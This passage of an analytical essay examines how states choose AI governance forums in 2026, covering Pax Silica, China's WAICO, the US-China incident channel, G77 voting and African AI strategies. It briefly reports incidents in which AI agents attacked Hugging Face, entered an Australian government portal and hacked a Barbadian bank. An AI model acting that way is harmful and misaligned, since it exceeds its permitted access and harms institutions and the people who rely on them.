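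The administration still sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, to the UN's first Global Dialogue, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. It put far more effort into Pax Silica, a club it had founded in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. At a summit in Washington in June 2026, ten new partners joined, bringing the number of signatories to 24, and 34 other countries signed a joint statement with the United States on a pro-growth approach to AI. The State Department then offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for projects such as a platform to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama.

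The stated reason for choosing Pax Silica is nearly the same as the risk it favours, which is disrupted or insecure supply rather than frontier risks or the AI divide. But some participants in a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought many signatories wanted assurances that they would keep access to American frontier models, after the US government had held up the release of one. If they were right, some governments joined a supply-chain club because they were worried about their own position in the AI divide.

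### China

Chinese officials have argued since 2023 that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, because every country has an equal voice there. In 2024, China sponsored resolution 78/311, which dealt mainly with the AI divide. This position also serves China's interests. In the General Assembly, China cannot be shut out as it is from the G7, it has many potential allies among developing states, and it can present American restrictions on chip exports as an obstacle to development.

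When Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, he gave a different reason, warning of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. President Xi Jinping promoted the plan that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting.

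Twenty-nine states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included ten African and twelve Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. One week later, speakers in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said WAICO had few African participants, which is hard to reconcile with ten of the 29 signatories being African. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

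The agreement has room for both ends of the scale. In Article 2, the signatories commit themselves to bridging the AI divide and to addressing AI risks collectively. Article 3 covers what the organisation will actually do, and Magliveras sets out its six functions:

- a platform that matches supply with demand among members;
- cooperation on capacity-building;
- alignment of strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
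- joint science and open-source development;
- support for global governance and for convergence with the UN process;
- cooperation with other international organisations.

Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) could discuss frontier risks under rules and standards, but none of its six functions specifically covers testing dangerous models or reporting incidents. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said in November that China would focus on practical cooperation and on capacity-building in the Global South (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*). From China's own account, it takes little inference to conclude that the AI divide comes first in WAICO.

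Opposition to export controls is a less explicit part of Waico's agenda. The day after the signing, Xi opened a conference in Shanghai and warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* reads as a rebuke of American policy. The signatories' commitment to an open and non-discriminatory environment for AI also suggests opposition to such controls.

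Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO as competitive regime creation, and it meets some of the conditions for that. China could not hope to reform the existing clubs from inside, because it had no realistic way into the G7 and the Global Partnership's values test was a barrier. It also had partners and money for a new organization. WAICO's open membership directly challenges the idea that states must share political values to make AI rules together.

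The case is weaker if the institution under challenge is the UN. The signatories wrote convergence with the UN process into Article 3, and Secretary-General Guterres attended the ceremony. In November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. China risked little by inviting the United States if it was sure of a refusal, but founders of a rival bloc do not usually offer their main rival a vote. Morse and Keohane's further condition is hard to apply so far, because the organisation is too new to compare its working rules with those of existing bodies.

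China's reasons for wanting WAICO are less obvious, since the UN already suited it. One likely reason is that WAICO will have its own budget to spend on training. Another may be human rights, which Guey and colleagues read as mattering much less in WAICO's founding texts than in those of the UN bodies. China may also want to use WAICO to influence the UN. Magliveras asks whether the UN could keep WAICO, as an organisation in its own right, out of the Global Dialogue if WAICO produced binding rules. Using WAICO this way would resemble what Japan did in Geneva when it offered the OECD and G7 texts to the wider membership.

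WAICO also fits Benvenisti and Downs's account only in part. China created a new venue, but it gave the organisation a permanent secretariat and accepted that two-thirds of members could outvote it if consensus fails. Perhaps a host that provides much of the technology can do without a formal veto. The other members also have some protection, because any of them can withdraw on one year's notice.

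### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi addressed some AI issues bilaterally at a summit in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to use the term "super intelligence", according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. American officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the term does not limit the subject to some future technology.

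The two governments' trade negotiators discussed AI during economic consultations just before the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken about the dialogue more than any other American official. As with intellectual property in the 1980s, negotiators in this setting could exchange concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs, though there is no public evidence that they have.

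Bessent said in a November speech that the dialogue was meant to help the two sides warn each other promptly of serious incidents and avoid misunderstandings. They also expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In the more general Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global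 Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend that principle to military decisions in general. That would be a large step if both governments meant it and could verify each other's compliance, but the only evidence for it so far is one official's description of a conversation.

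At the same APEC summit, Trump said the United States opposed any form of globalist regulation of AI, although he admitted the technology had some bad elements that needed careful handling, according to the news agency Interfax-Ukraine. The bilateral dialogue fits both positions because it lets the administration discuss dangers without giving an international body any say over American companies.

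The dialogue's agenda focuses more narrowly on frontier risks than anything the two governments have supported together at the UN since 2024. It also includes military AI, which both the Global Dialogue and WAICO exclude. The AI divide hardly features in the published aims, probably because neither country is disadvantaged by it. This fits the idea that a forum's membership shapes its risk agenda, since two AI powers can easily agree to leave out a problem they do not have.

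But the order of events suggests that the agenda also determined which countries took part. China ratified its agreement on an organisation for capacity-building on 6 November and discussed human control with Trump on 19 November. It seems to have taken each subject to the forum where it expected progress, much as the United States had done with supply chains and AI incidents. Both governments already had reasons to discuss loss of control with each other. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face ten weeks before the September agreement, and only a handful of countries have companies that could cause or detect such an incident.

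Chinese motives are the harder of the two to judge. Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would wait for evidence of human-level AI before taking catastrophic risks seriously, or had already begun to change their minds because of recent American models. Xi's remarks in November fit the second view, but a leader who wants stable relations with Washington might say the same without being especially worried.

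Even this narrow forum leaves out the sharpest dispute, which is over access to advanced chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and the Chinese government objected. Other countries have no seat in the forum, so a warning shared between the US and China might not reach Australia, even though an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal in June. The two presidents were due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

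### Britain, Japan and the European Union

In 2023 Britain wanted to discuss frontier AI risks with all the main AI powers. The G7 did not include China, and the UN would have brought in nearly 190 other governments, so Britain created the Bletchley Park summit to suit its agenda and chose the guests itself. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak openly defended the invitation to China, saying that no serious AI strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

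Japan had less freedom to choose because it held the G7 presidency that year, so it used that forum. It said it wanted common principles for advanced AI, and the code of conduct that followed featured frontier risks prominently. Officials have continued the process and updated its reporting framework for companies in May 2026. However, a state cannot make later hosts care about a process it started during its presidency, and Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts from Évian in June 2026 did not refer to this one.

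The European Union hardly has to choose, because it takes part in the G7, the network of testing institutes and the UN's Global Dialogue, and it joined Pax Silica in June 2026. Less than two weeks after it joined, the Commission official Roberto Viola told the Global Dialogue that governments needed a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU may be using the UN to discourage weaker standards abroad, which would put companies under its own AI Act at a disadvantage, and Pax Silica to protect its supply of chips. Few governments could staff all of these forums, as Drezner argues.

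### Weaker states and rivalry between forums

Cihon and colleagues say that weak states and non-state groups can also challenge the status quo by moving between forums, though they accept that the United States has led most successful moves.

Developing countries also switched forums on intellectual property, which was Helfer's main subject. After the WTO's TRIPS agreement of 1994, they and campaigners took the issue of patents on medicines to the World Health Organization and UN human-rights bodies, and patents on plants to forums on biodiversity and agriculture. They returned to the WTO with arguments and allies from those forums. In 2001 trade ministers declared that TRIPS should not prevent members from protecting public health. The agreement remained in place, but developing countries had changed how other governments interpreted it.

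Some smaller states now make use of the rivalry over AI. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, so it can look to both Washington and Beijing for help. El Salvador joined Pax Silica shortly before it co-chaired the first Global Dialogue. Kenya belongs to WAICO and the network of testing institutes, and France involved it in the G7's discussions at Évian.

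These states probably want chips, training and influence more than they want a forum to address particular risks. They also have less bargaining power than the leading states. In the numerical example above, the universal body gave up 4 points to keep a leading power. It would give up far less to keep Kazakhstan, and Kazakhstan's departure would not stop Pax Silica or WAICO from working.

Rivalry between forums might also make governments act sooner. Cihon and colleagues cite campaigners who, frustrated by slow talks on autonomous weapons, threatened to take the subject to another forum, as opponents of landmines had done. Such a threat can speed up the original talks. It can also encourage everyone else to look for a more convenient forum, which may produce a weak agreement that nobody carries out.

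The AI forums have appeared quickly. WAICO went from proposal to signature in less than a year, and Pax Silica had 24 signatories about six months after its launch. Competition may be part of the reason, since both are offered to some of the same countries. However, creating a forum does not necessarily reduce a risk. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise complained that Pax Silica had no public roadmap and that WAICO offered no clear commitments, and several feared that together the two would divide the debate into two camps.

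The incident channel between the United States and China is a better candidate for early action, because it addresses a specific danger and came within three months of the attack on Hugging Face. Its origin does not clearly support the argument from rivalry, though. Dario Amodei had asked the Security Council for an international system of incident reporting days before the two presidents announced the channel, but the presidents' teams were already discussing AI by then. Nobody has shown that either government agreed to the channel to get ahead of the UN.

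## Why most developing states prefer universal membership

Leading powers can move an issue to a friendlier forum or found a new one, but few developing countries can. Most developing countries want governments to make AI rules at the United Nations, where they already have a seat. They usually negotiate there through the Group of 77 (G77), a coalition founded by 77 developing countries in 1964 that now has 134 members. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of that size, says many of these countries value the UN for its legitimacy, because no other platform lets every country help shape global rules. They also have more practical reasons, which concern votes, the subjects covered, costs and access to the technology.

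### A say for the countries affected

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the General Assembly on 24 September 2026 that AI will affect every state and so "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects her statement and others from that week. Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, said that "Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules". Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, objected to a future in which the Global South hosts data centres while others make the decisions, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026).

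These speeches rest on the principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. That principle supports a right to be heard better than it supports equal votes. India has about 5,000 times as many people as Barbados, so a rule that gave states influence in proportion to the people affected would not give the two equal votes, as the General Assembly does. Governments also represent their people imperfectly, particularly when the danger is surveillance by the government itself. A club could satisfy a weak version of the principle by consulting outsiders, though it could still ignore them.

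Some governments also argue that their countries deserve a say because of what they contribute to AI. Lamola cited Africa's critical minerals, and Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, cited cobalt. Two civil-society coalitions extended the argument to labour, land, energy and water in the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). This is a good argument for a share of the profits, but it is less clear why a country that mines cobalt should help decide how to test a model for biological misuse. A country with minerals to sell may also get more for them in a supply-chain club such as Pax Silica than in the General Assembly.

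Experience with tax and debt, which Oweke compares with AI, gives developing countries a stronger reason to want a seat early. Many governments thought an OECD plan for taxing multinational companies divided taxing rights unfairly, so they turned to the UN for a tax convention. Indebted countries have similarly set up a borrowers' platform at the UN to counter a system that creditors largely run. In both cases they were trying to correct existing arrangements, which is slow and difficult. On AI they hope to avoid becoming dependent on technology and rules they had no part in making.

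The tax case also shows that developing states can use their UN majority to open talks in the forum they prefer, but cannot ensure that the world's largest economy stays in them. In November 2023, a General Assembly committee voted by 125 to 48 to start work on the convention, over the objections of most rich countries. The United States walked out of the negotiations in February 2025.

### What the G77's votes can do

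All of the G77's 134 members can vote in the General Assembly except the State of Palestine, which is a UN observer. The other 133 make up 69% of the UN's 193 members. If every state votes, a simple majority takes 97 votes and a two-thirds majority takes 129. The group could lose 36 of its own votes and still win an ordinary vote without outside votes, but only four on a question that needs two-thirds.

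Developing states seldom have to use their majority in the UN General Assembly on AI, since the Assembly adopted its main AI resolutions without a vote. The majority still helps them in negotiations, because everyone knows who would win a vote if talks broke down. It helps less when the result is a non-binding resolution, which a country with leading AI companies can ignore with few consequences.

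Acting as a bloc has a drawback for members with priorities that some others don't share. The G77 normally agrees on a position by consensus before it negotiates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all 133 voting members want help with computing power, while 80 want strict testing of frontier models, 30 oppose it and 23 don't mind. The group will ask for computing power and leave testing out, because 30 members object. But if 50 of the 60 states outside the group also want testing, then testing has 130 supporters in the Assembly, enough for a two-thirds majority.

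| Proposal | Supporters among the G77's voting members (133) | Supporters outside it (60) | Total (193) | Does the G77 ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with computing power | 133 | 30 | 163 | Yes |
| Strict testing of frontier models | 80 | 50 | 130 | No |

A risk could therefore be left out of the G77's position even though most members cared about it. Nobody has shown that this has happened to frontier risks, but the possibility makes a joint G77 statement about the AI divide poor evidence of what any one member thinks about other dangers.

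### Room for the AI divide

The UN's remit includes economic development, so delegations don't have to justify putting poor countries' access to AI on the agenda. Suminwa told the General Assembly that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide", and backed both the Global Dialogue and a proposed fund for capacity-building. Prime Minister Tarique Rahman of Bangladesh gave nearly the same warning and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access.

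Developing states have so far had more success getting the subject discussed than getting money for it. In July, Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, called it "crystal clear" that states would create a global AI fund, but she named no amount, according to Dawn's *Don’t let AI shape humanity’s future*. Four months later, Secretary-General Guterres was still describing the fund as something he had proposed. By then, a UN-supported network for capacity-building had grown to 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

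A forum does not need universal membership to take up these subjects, however. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, a study from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, analysed 327 official documents and press releases on AI from 2015 to 2024. They came from four bodies with limited membership:

- 99 from the African Union;
- 85 from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN);
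- 72 from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC);
- 71 from the Group of 20 (G20) major economies.

A language model first sorted the material by theme. The researchers then checked the quotations, developed the themes by hand and mapped the connections between them. They found that all four bodies prioritised the same ten themes: digital transformation, the digital economy, transformative AI, gender equality, policy development, education and skills, international cooperation, work, climate and environment, and AI strategy. Skills and economic development feature prominently, although none of the four bodies is open to every state. A forum's remit and its members' interests therefore seem to influence these priorities more than whether it admits every state.

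The agreement among the four is less impressive than the number ten suggests, partly because "AI strategy and policy" would appear in almost any government's AI documents. APEC and the G20 also include rich countries such as the United States and Japan, so the study does not isolate the views of developing states. According to the study, different tools achieve the same results. For example, APEC uses supervised trials to reduce bias, while the African Union calls for data that represent Africans. But a government's documented promise to reduce bias is not evidence that any of these tools reduced it.

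Neither safety nor frontier risks are among the ten shared themes, though the documents may still mention them, and Turobov and colleagues say ASEAN leads in cybersecurity. The documents also end in 2024, before the incidents that put loss of control on the UN's programme.

### One forum or several

A small foreign ministry saves money if governments discuss AI in one place. Almost every UN member already keeps diplomats in New York, and most keep some in Geneva, so those diplomats can attend the Global Dialogue without paying for flights and hotels. A summit that moves from Paris to New Delhi doesn't offer this saving.

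In a hypothetical example, a ministry has 60 working days a year to spend on AI diplomacy. Following a forum takes 10 days, and drafting proposals and finding allies there takes another 20. The ministry can be active in two forums or only follow six. A richer ministry with 180 days could be active in all six. Spreading the same discussions over more forums widens the gap between the two ministries, even if every forum invites both.

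But the UN itself contains several forums that deal with AI. Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation who worked on the Global Digital Compact, described their history to the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg. An expert appointed by the Human Rights Council raised the issue of autonomous weapons in 2013, and arms-control talks followed in 2014. The Council began adopting AI resolutions in 2019, and UNESCO completed its ethics principles in 2021. The General Assembly, the Global Dialogue and the Security Council bring the total to at least six forums for a diplomat to follow. The ministry with 60 days would need all of them just to attend the meetings.

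There is better evidence that the UN made it easier for countries to take part for the first time. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had not taken part in discussions on AI governance before, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. That would be about two-thirds of the 163 delegations. He must have meant a narrower set of discussions, since all 193 UN members had already taken part in General Assembly resolutions on AI and more than 100 countries had sent delegations to New Delhi. Still, the figure is close to the 118 countries that were outside all the main initiatives in an earlier count, so the Dialogue probably reached governments that the clubs had not.

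### Safety and restricted access

Dwan recalls that during the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, some developing countries responded to proposals on AI safety by asking, "Are you framing safety as a way to prevent access?" They feared another nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, made a similar point at the Security Council in September 2026. He said that his government took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

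The nuclear comparison partly supports this fear, because a club of suppliers did limit access in the name of safety. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five states with nuclear weapons, and the other parties promise not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, a small group of exporting countries agreed on controls over what they would sell. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty and have long complained that the system discriminates.

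Yet the treaty was the work of the wider UN membership as well as a club. The General Assembly endorsed it by 95 votes to 4, and nearly every state has since joined. Universal membership gave developing countries a say in the bargain, but they still accepted unequal terms. Many of them presumably thought that fewer nuclear powers would make them safer too.

Whether a slowdown in AI would keep others out depends on how governments design it. In the following example, a leading developer starts with a capability score of 100 and gains 20 points a year, while a newcomer starts at 40 and gains 15. The numbers are invented, and real capabilities don't fit on one scale.

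| Rule | Leader after four years | Newcomer after four years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 100 | 80 |
| Systems above 100 may gain only 5 points a year | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| The same limit, and only developers already above 60 may exceed 60 | 120 | 60 | 60 |

A limit on the pace of frontier AI development lets newcomers catch up, so a country that cares only about the gap should want one. But if a licensing rule that favours established developers is added, the slowdown becomes gatekeeping, because newcomers can never exceed the limit. Pakistan's position is therefore consistent, because a government can support pacing and still want to be present when others write the details.

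A universal body is only one way to secure access to AI, and a single government can still restrict that access. The United States imposed its controls on advanced chips under its own law, and a UN vote would not lift them. Companies can also decide which customers may use their models.

### Disagreements among developing states

Governments asked for different things in their September 2026 speeches, so it is hard to describe a single position. The table lists each government's main request, mostly as Jahangir and Hendrix report it, and the kind of forum that would suit it.

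| Government | Request | Forum that would suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Barbados | Rules that every state could help shape | A universal body |
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI | A universal body that can negotiate treaties |
| DR Congo | A capacity-building fund and support for the Global Dialogue | The UN, if it can raise money |
| South Africa | An African part in making rules | Any forum where Africa has real influence |
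| Pakistan | Pacing that does not block access | A forum that includes both AI powers and latecomers |
| India | National freedom to build and use AI | Any forum that leaves most choices to states |
| Nigeria | Attention to AI's benefits and investment in its industry | Any forum that brings partners and capital |
| Argentina | No regulation in advance of proven harm | Perhaps none |

Mottley and Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, want common rules. India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation" to shape its own AI ecosystem. A strong UN treaty could limit that right as easily as protect it. In the same speech, Jaishankar also said that the misuse of AI was sharpening bias and weakening mutual respect, according to NDTV's *Every Nation Has Right To Shape Its AI Ecosystem*. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected to governments having the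 power to limit what others create, and promised "to not regulate preemptively".

Nigeria's speech contained the plainest rejection of putting risk first. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", said Vice-President Kashim Shettima, who spoke for President Bola Tinubu. He compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hand and save a life in a surgeon's, and attributed much of the anxiety about AI to distrust among countries. The full text in allAfrica's *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly* (2026) also includes a demand for at least two permanent African seats on the Security Council, with a veto for as long as the veto exists. Nigeria evidently objects to Africa's exclusion from small bodies with special privileges rather than to the bodies themselves.

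Other developing states take the same practical view of clubs. Kenya belongs to the network of institutes that test advanced AI, India hosted the 2026 summit, and Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. But WAICO has not replaced the UN for most of the G77. It listed 37 members in August 2026, and at least three of them (Russia, Belarus and Serbia) are outside the G77, so at least 100 of the group's 134 members had not joined.

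### Risk in African AI strategies

Speeches at the UN are short, and leaders write them partly for audiences at home. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read a wider range of African documents: 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten countries and the African Union, and the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the Union. They rated each government's tone and its emphasis on development and on safety, and also rated the strategies for institutional detail.

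All 14 strategies received the top rating for their emphasis on development. Their safety ratings were high for two, medium to high for five, medium for one and low for six. Ten of the governments received safety ratings for both their strategies and their public statements.

| Government | Safety in the strategy | Safety in public statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
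| Kenya | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| African Union | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Ghana | Medium to high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium to high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium to high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium to high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

Four of the ten governments paid less attention to safety in public than in their strategies, and only South Africa paid more. Nigeria's strategy has a formal system for assessing and classifying risks, but its speech about paranoia gave no indication of this. An observer who judged governments only by their speeches would underestimate how much thought some had given to safety.

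Most of that thought concerned what Iluobe and Selvan call "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms, privacy breaches, cybercrime and lost jobs. They found little sustained attention to "structural" risks, meaning concentrated power, weaker democratic control, dependence on foreign technology, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. Morocco went further than the others in discussing the dangers of advanced AI.

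The structural category covers both loss of control and dependence on foreign companies, so it is not the same as frontier risks. African ministers complained repeatedly in New York about that dependence. The category's boundary is also hard to apply. Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of large platforms, which a different reader might well have called structural. The ratings are the judgements of two researchers, who report no check by independent coders.

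The sample probably makes Africa look more active on AI than it is. Iluobe and Selvan point out that most African states have no AI strategy, so the governments in the sample are the continent's most active. The researchers also selected speeches mainly about AI and had to leave out some material because of language. A government can promise more in a strategy than its ministries can carry out, so even a high rating doesn't mean that anyone is testing models.

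### Judgement, expertise or framing

Governments may pay little attention to frontier risks because they have considered them and concluded that other things matter more. A finance minister whose country lacks hospitals and reliable electricity may reasonably spend the next dollar on those. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said that his country's slumber worries him more than AI. Nigeria's speech also seems to reflect a considered judgement, since its officials had already studied the risks for their own strategy.

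Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this argument but object to treating safety as a luxury for later, because disinformation and surveillance already do harm in Africa. They are right about those harms, but their objection is weaker for loss of control, where the evidence comes mainly from tests and incidents in American companies and the scale of the danger is uncertain. A poor government can take disinformation seriously and still leave loss of control to other governments.

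Scarce expertise is another possible explanation. By one estimate that Iluobe and Selvan cite, Africa produces less than 0.5% of the world's machine-learning and large language models. Few African officials can therefore talk to someone who has tested an advanced system. If expertise is the main obstacle, attention to safety should rise as governments gain testers and hear more evidence. Dwan sees a new consensus forming at the UN that governments need to discuss AI safety, which would fit this explanation, but also the simpler one that the events of 2026 frightened people. Kenya, which belongs to the testing network, rates fairly well on safety in both kinds of document, but it may have joined because its officials were already interested.

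How the question is framed can also affect how governments respond. A government that hears "safety" as a request to slow down has reason to resist, but it may answer differently if asked who will pay when an AI agent robs a bank. Mottley faced a similar question in November, at an AI safety summit that Barbados hosted with the UN in Bridgetown. According to UA.News, when asked about an agent that hacked a Barbadian bank, she supported holding the company behind the model responsible and agreed that a government should be able to cut off access to models in an emergency.

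Language also makes safety a local problem. The UN's Scientific Panel published a brief on the importance of testing models in countries' own languages. Panel member Vukosi Marivate said that models perform worse, and may be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Testing whether a model will help someone make a weapon when asked in Creole addresses both the AI divide and a frontier risk.

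Framing has the best support of the three explanations, because the apparent priorities of the governments of Nigeria and Barbados both shifted with the setting or the question. The explanations also overlap, since officials with little expertise depend on others to frame the issue. Iluobe and Selvan suggest that large technology firms help frame it by promoting adoption. Researchers could test the explanations fairly by giving several ministries the same technical briefing, then asking half of them about "slowing frontier AI" and half about "liability for damage by frontier AI". If the answers differed sharply, framing would matter. If both groups still put hospitals first, judgement would be the better explanation.

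### What a seat is worth

All the arguments for universal membership depend on a seat bringing influence. At the Global Dialogue, a seat brought very little speaking time. UN meetings normally run for three hours each morning and afternoon, so two days provide about 12 hours. If 163 delegations shared that time equally and nobody else spoke, each would have 4.4 minutes. If panels, companies and civil society took half the time, each delegation would have about two minutes.

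An ambassador who attends alone counts as one delegation, just like a team of ten with lawyers and engineers, but cannot be in two meetings at once. Delegations with more staff can gain an advantage despite this equal status by meeting allies and passing around drafts in the corridors. Travel support for developing countries depends on donations, so a government without a donor may have to send whichever diplomat already lives in Geneva, who may know much about trade or refugees but little about AI.

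The G77 reduces this problem by letting its members negotiate as a group. One negotiator who speaks for 134 countries gets more attention than 134 ambassadors with two minutes each, but can only take positions that all of those countries accept.

Civil-society groups judged the first Dialogue by its results as well as its attendance. Aneja and Gupta welcomed the choice of two small countries as co-chairs and the months of consultations beforehand, when the organisers asked participants how to structure the meeting. But they could not tell how the organisers would use the suggestions. They also argued that seating officials, executives and activists in one room does not make them equally powerful. In their view, the discussions seldom identified the companies and governments responsible for the harms.

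The two coalitions behind the joint statement had asked for five commitments three days before the meeting:

- an end to "AI extractivism", their term for taking labour, minerals and energy from the South;
- an agreement that countries share responsibilities but that richer ones bear more, as in climate talks;
- action on corporations that escape accountability;
- a data governance framework that makes the world more equal;
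- investment in public computing power for the whole world.

Only the last has a fairly clear counterpart among the Co-Chairs' areas of convergence, which include sustained investment to close divides in computing power. The Co-Chairs were looking for points on which everyone agreed, so not every demand could be expected to appear. Even so, the comparison suggests that a seat helps most with requests that powerful participants can grant without giving up much, since developing countries got recognition of the AI divide but the coalitions did not get a rule on corporate accountability.

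Influence also depends on who else attends. Aneja and Gupta regret that the United States stayed out of the Dialogue or took only a marginal part, although it did send an adviser. Developing countries may have found the discussion easier to shape because the country with the leading AI companies was barely involved, but this also made the discussion less likely to affect those companies.

A seat in a club can be worth more to the country that holds it than a vote in the General Assembly. Kenya is one of ten members of the testing network, which works by consensus, so it can in principle block guidance it dislikes, while in the General Assembly it has one vote in 193. Other African countries gain from Kenya's seat only if Kenya speaks for them, which they cannot make it do. Iluobe and Selvan cite research finding that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African conditions,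 so even one African member could improve the tests.

### Developing states' own interest in preventing catastrophe

Developing countries have reason to worry about frontier risks as well as the AI divide. A pandemic that someone started with the help of AI would spread beyond the country that built the model, and countries with weak health systems would probably suffer more deaths per person. The same goes for an attack on banks or power grids. Prime Minister John Briceño of Belize told the UN in September that badly governed AI could "expose critical systems" as well as deepen inequality and leave countries dependent on others, according to The Straits Times.

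Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, has raised both concerns. In November its ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, asked the Security Council for all UN members to take part in developing new technologies. He also said that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons and that nobody should use AI to target the systems that command them, according to Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026). Pakistan has an obvious interest in avoiding a war by miscalculation, regardless of its views on access to chips.

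Self-interest can explain why developing states spend little on frontier safety even if they have much to lose. A small state with a 1% chance of losing $10 billion in an AI catastrophe has an expected loss of $100 million (these numbers are again invented).

- Acting alone, it spends $5 million on safety and lowers the chance from 1% to 0.99%. This saves it $1 million on average, so the programme is a bad investment.
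- Acting with 99 similar states that each spend $5 million, it helps lower the chance to 0.5%. This saves each of them $50 million, so the joint programme is a very good one.

The state has good reason to want strong collective rules and to do almost nothing on its own. A researcher who found no frontier-safety budget there might wrongly conclude that the government didn't care. The example also shows a weakness of voluntary cooperation, since each state would do better still if the other 99 paid and it did not. And 100 states without AI companies may be unable to lower the risk by half a percentage point, however much they spend, unless the states that host those companies cooperate.

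Barbados argued for universal membership in September, then hosted a summit in Bridgetown in November that was about AI safety from the start. The organisers wanted to close the gap between fast-growing risks and many countries' ability to respond, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The summit ended with a call for UN members to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported. Guterres wanted the framework to include coordinated testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of frontier models. One small island state does not represent 134 countries, and the UN's leadership helped set the summit's subject. Still, Barbados asked for both universal membership and frontier safeguards, and Mottley seems to have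 seen no conflict between them.

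## Whether wider membership weakens action on frontier risks

Barbados wants both universal membership and safeguards on frontier AI, but much of the research on international agreements suggests that governments get less of one when they insist on the other. The argument for handling frontier risks in a club runs like this:

1. Only a few states host companies that build frontier AI, so the rest have little to regulate.
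2. Small groups agree faster than large ones.
3. When many states must all agree, the terms fall to what the least willing will accept.
4. The host states should therefore make the rules among themselves and admit others later, if at all.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that the states left out cannot undo what the club achieves.

### How few states host the developers

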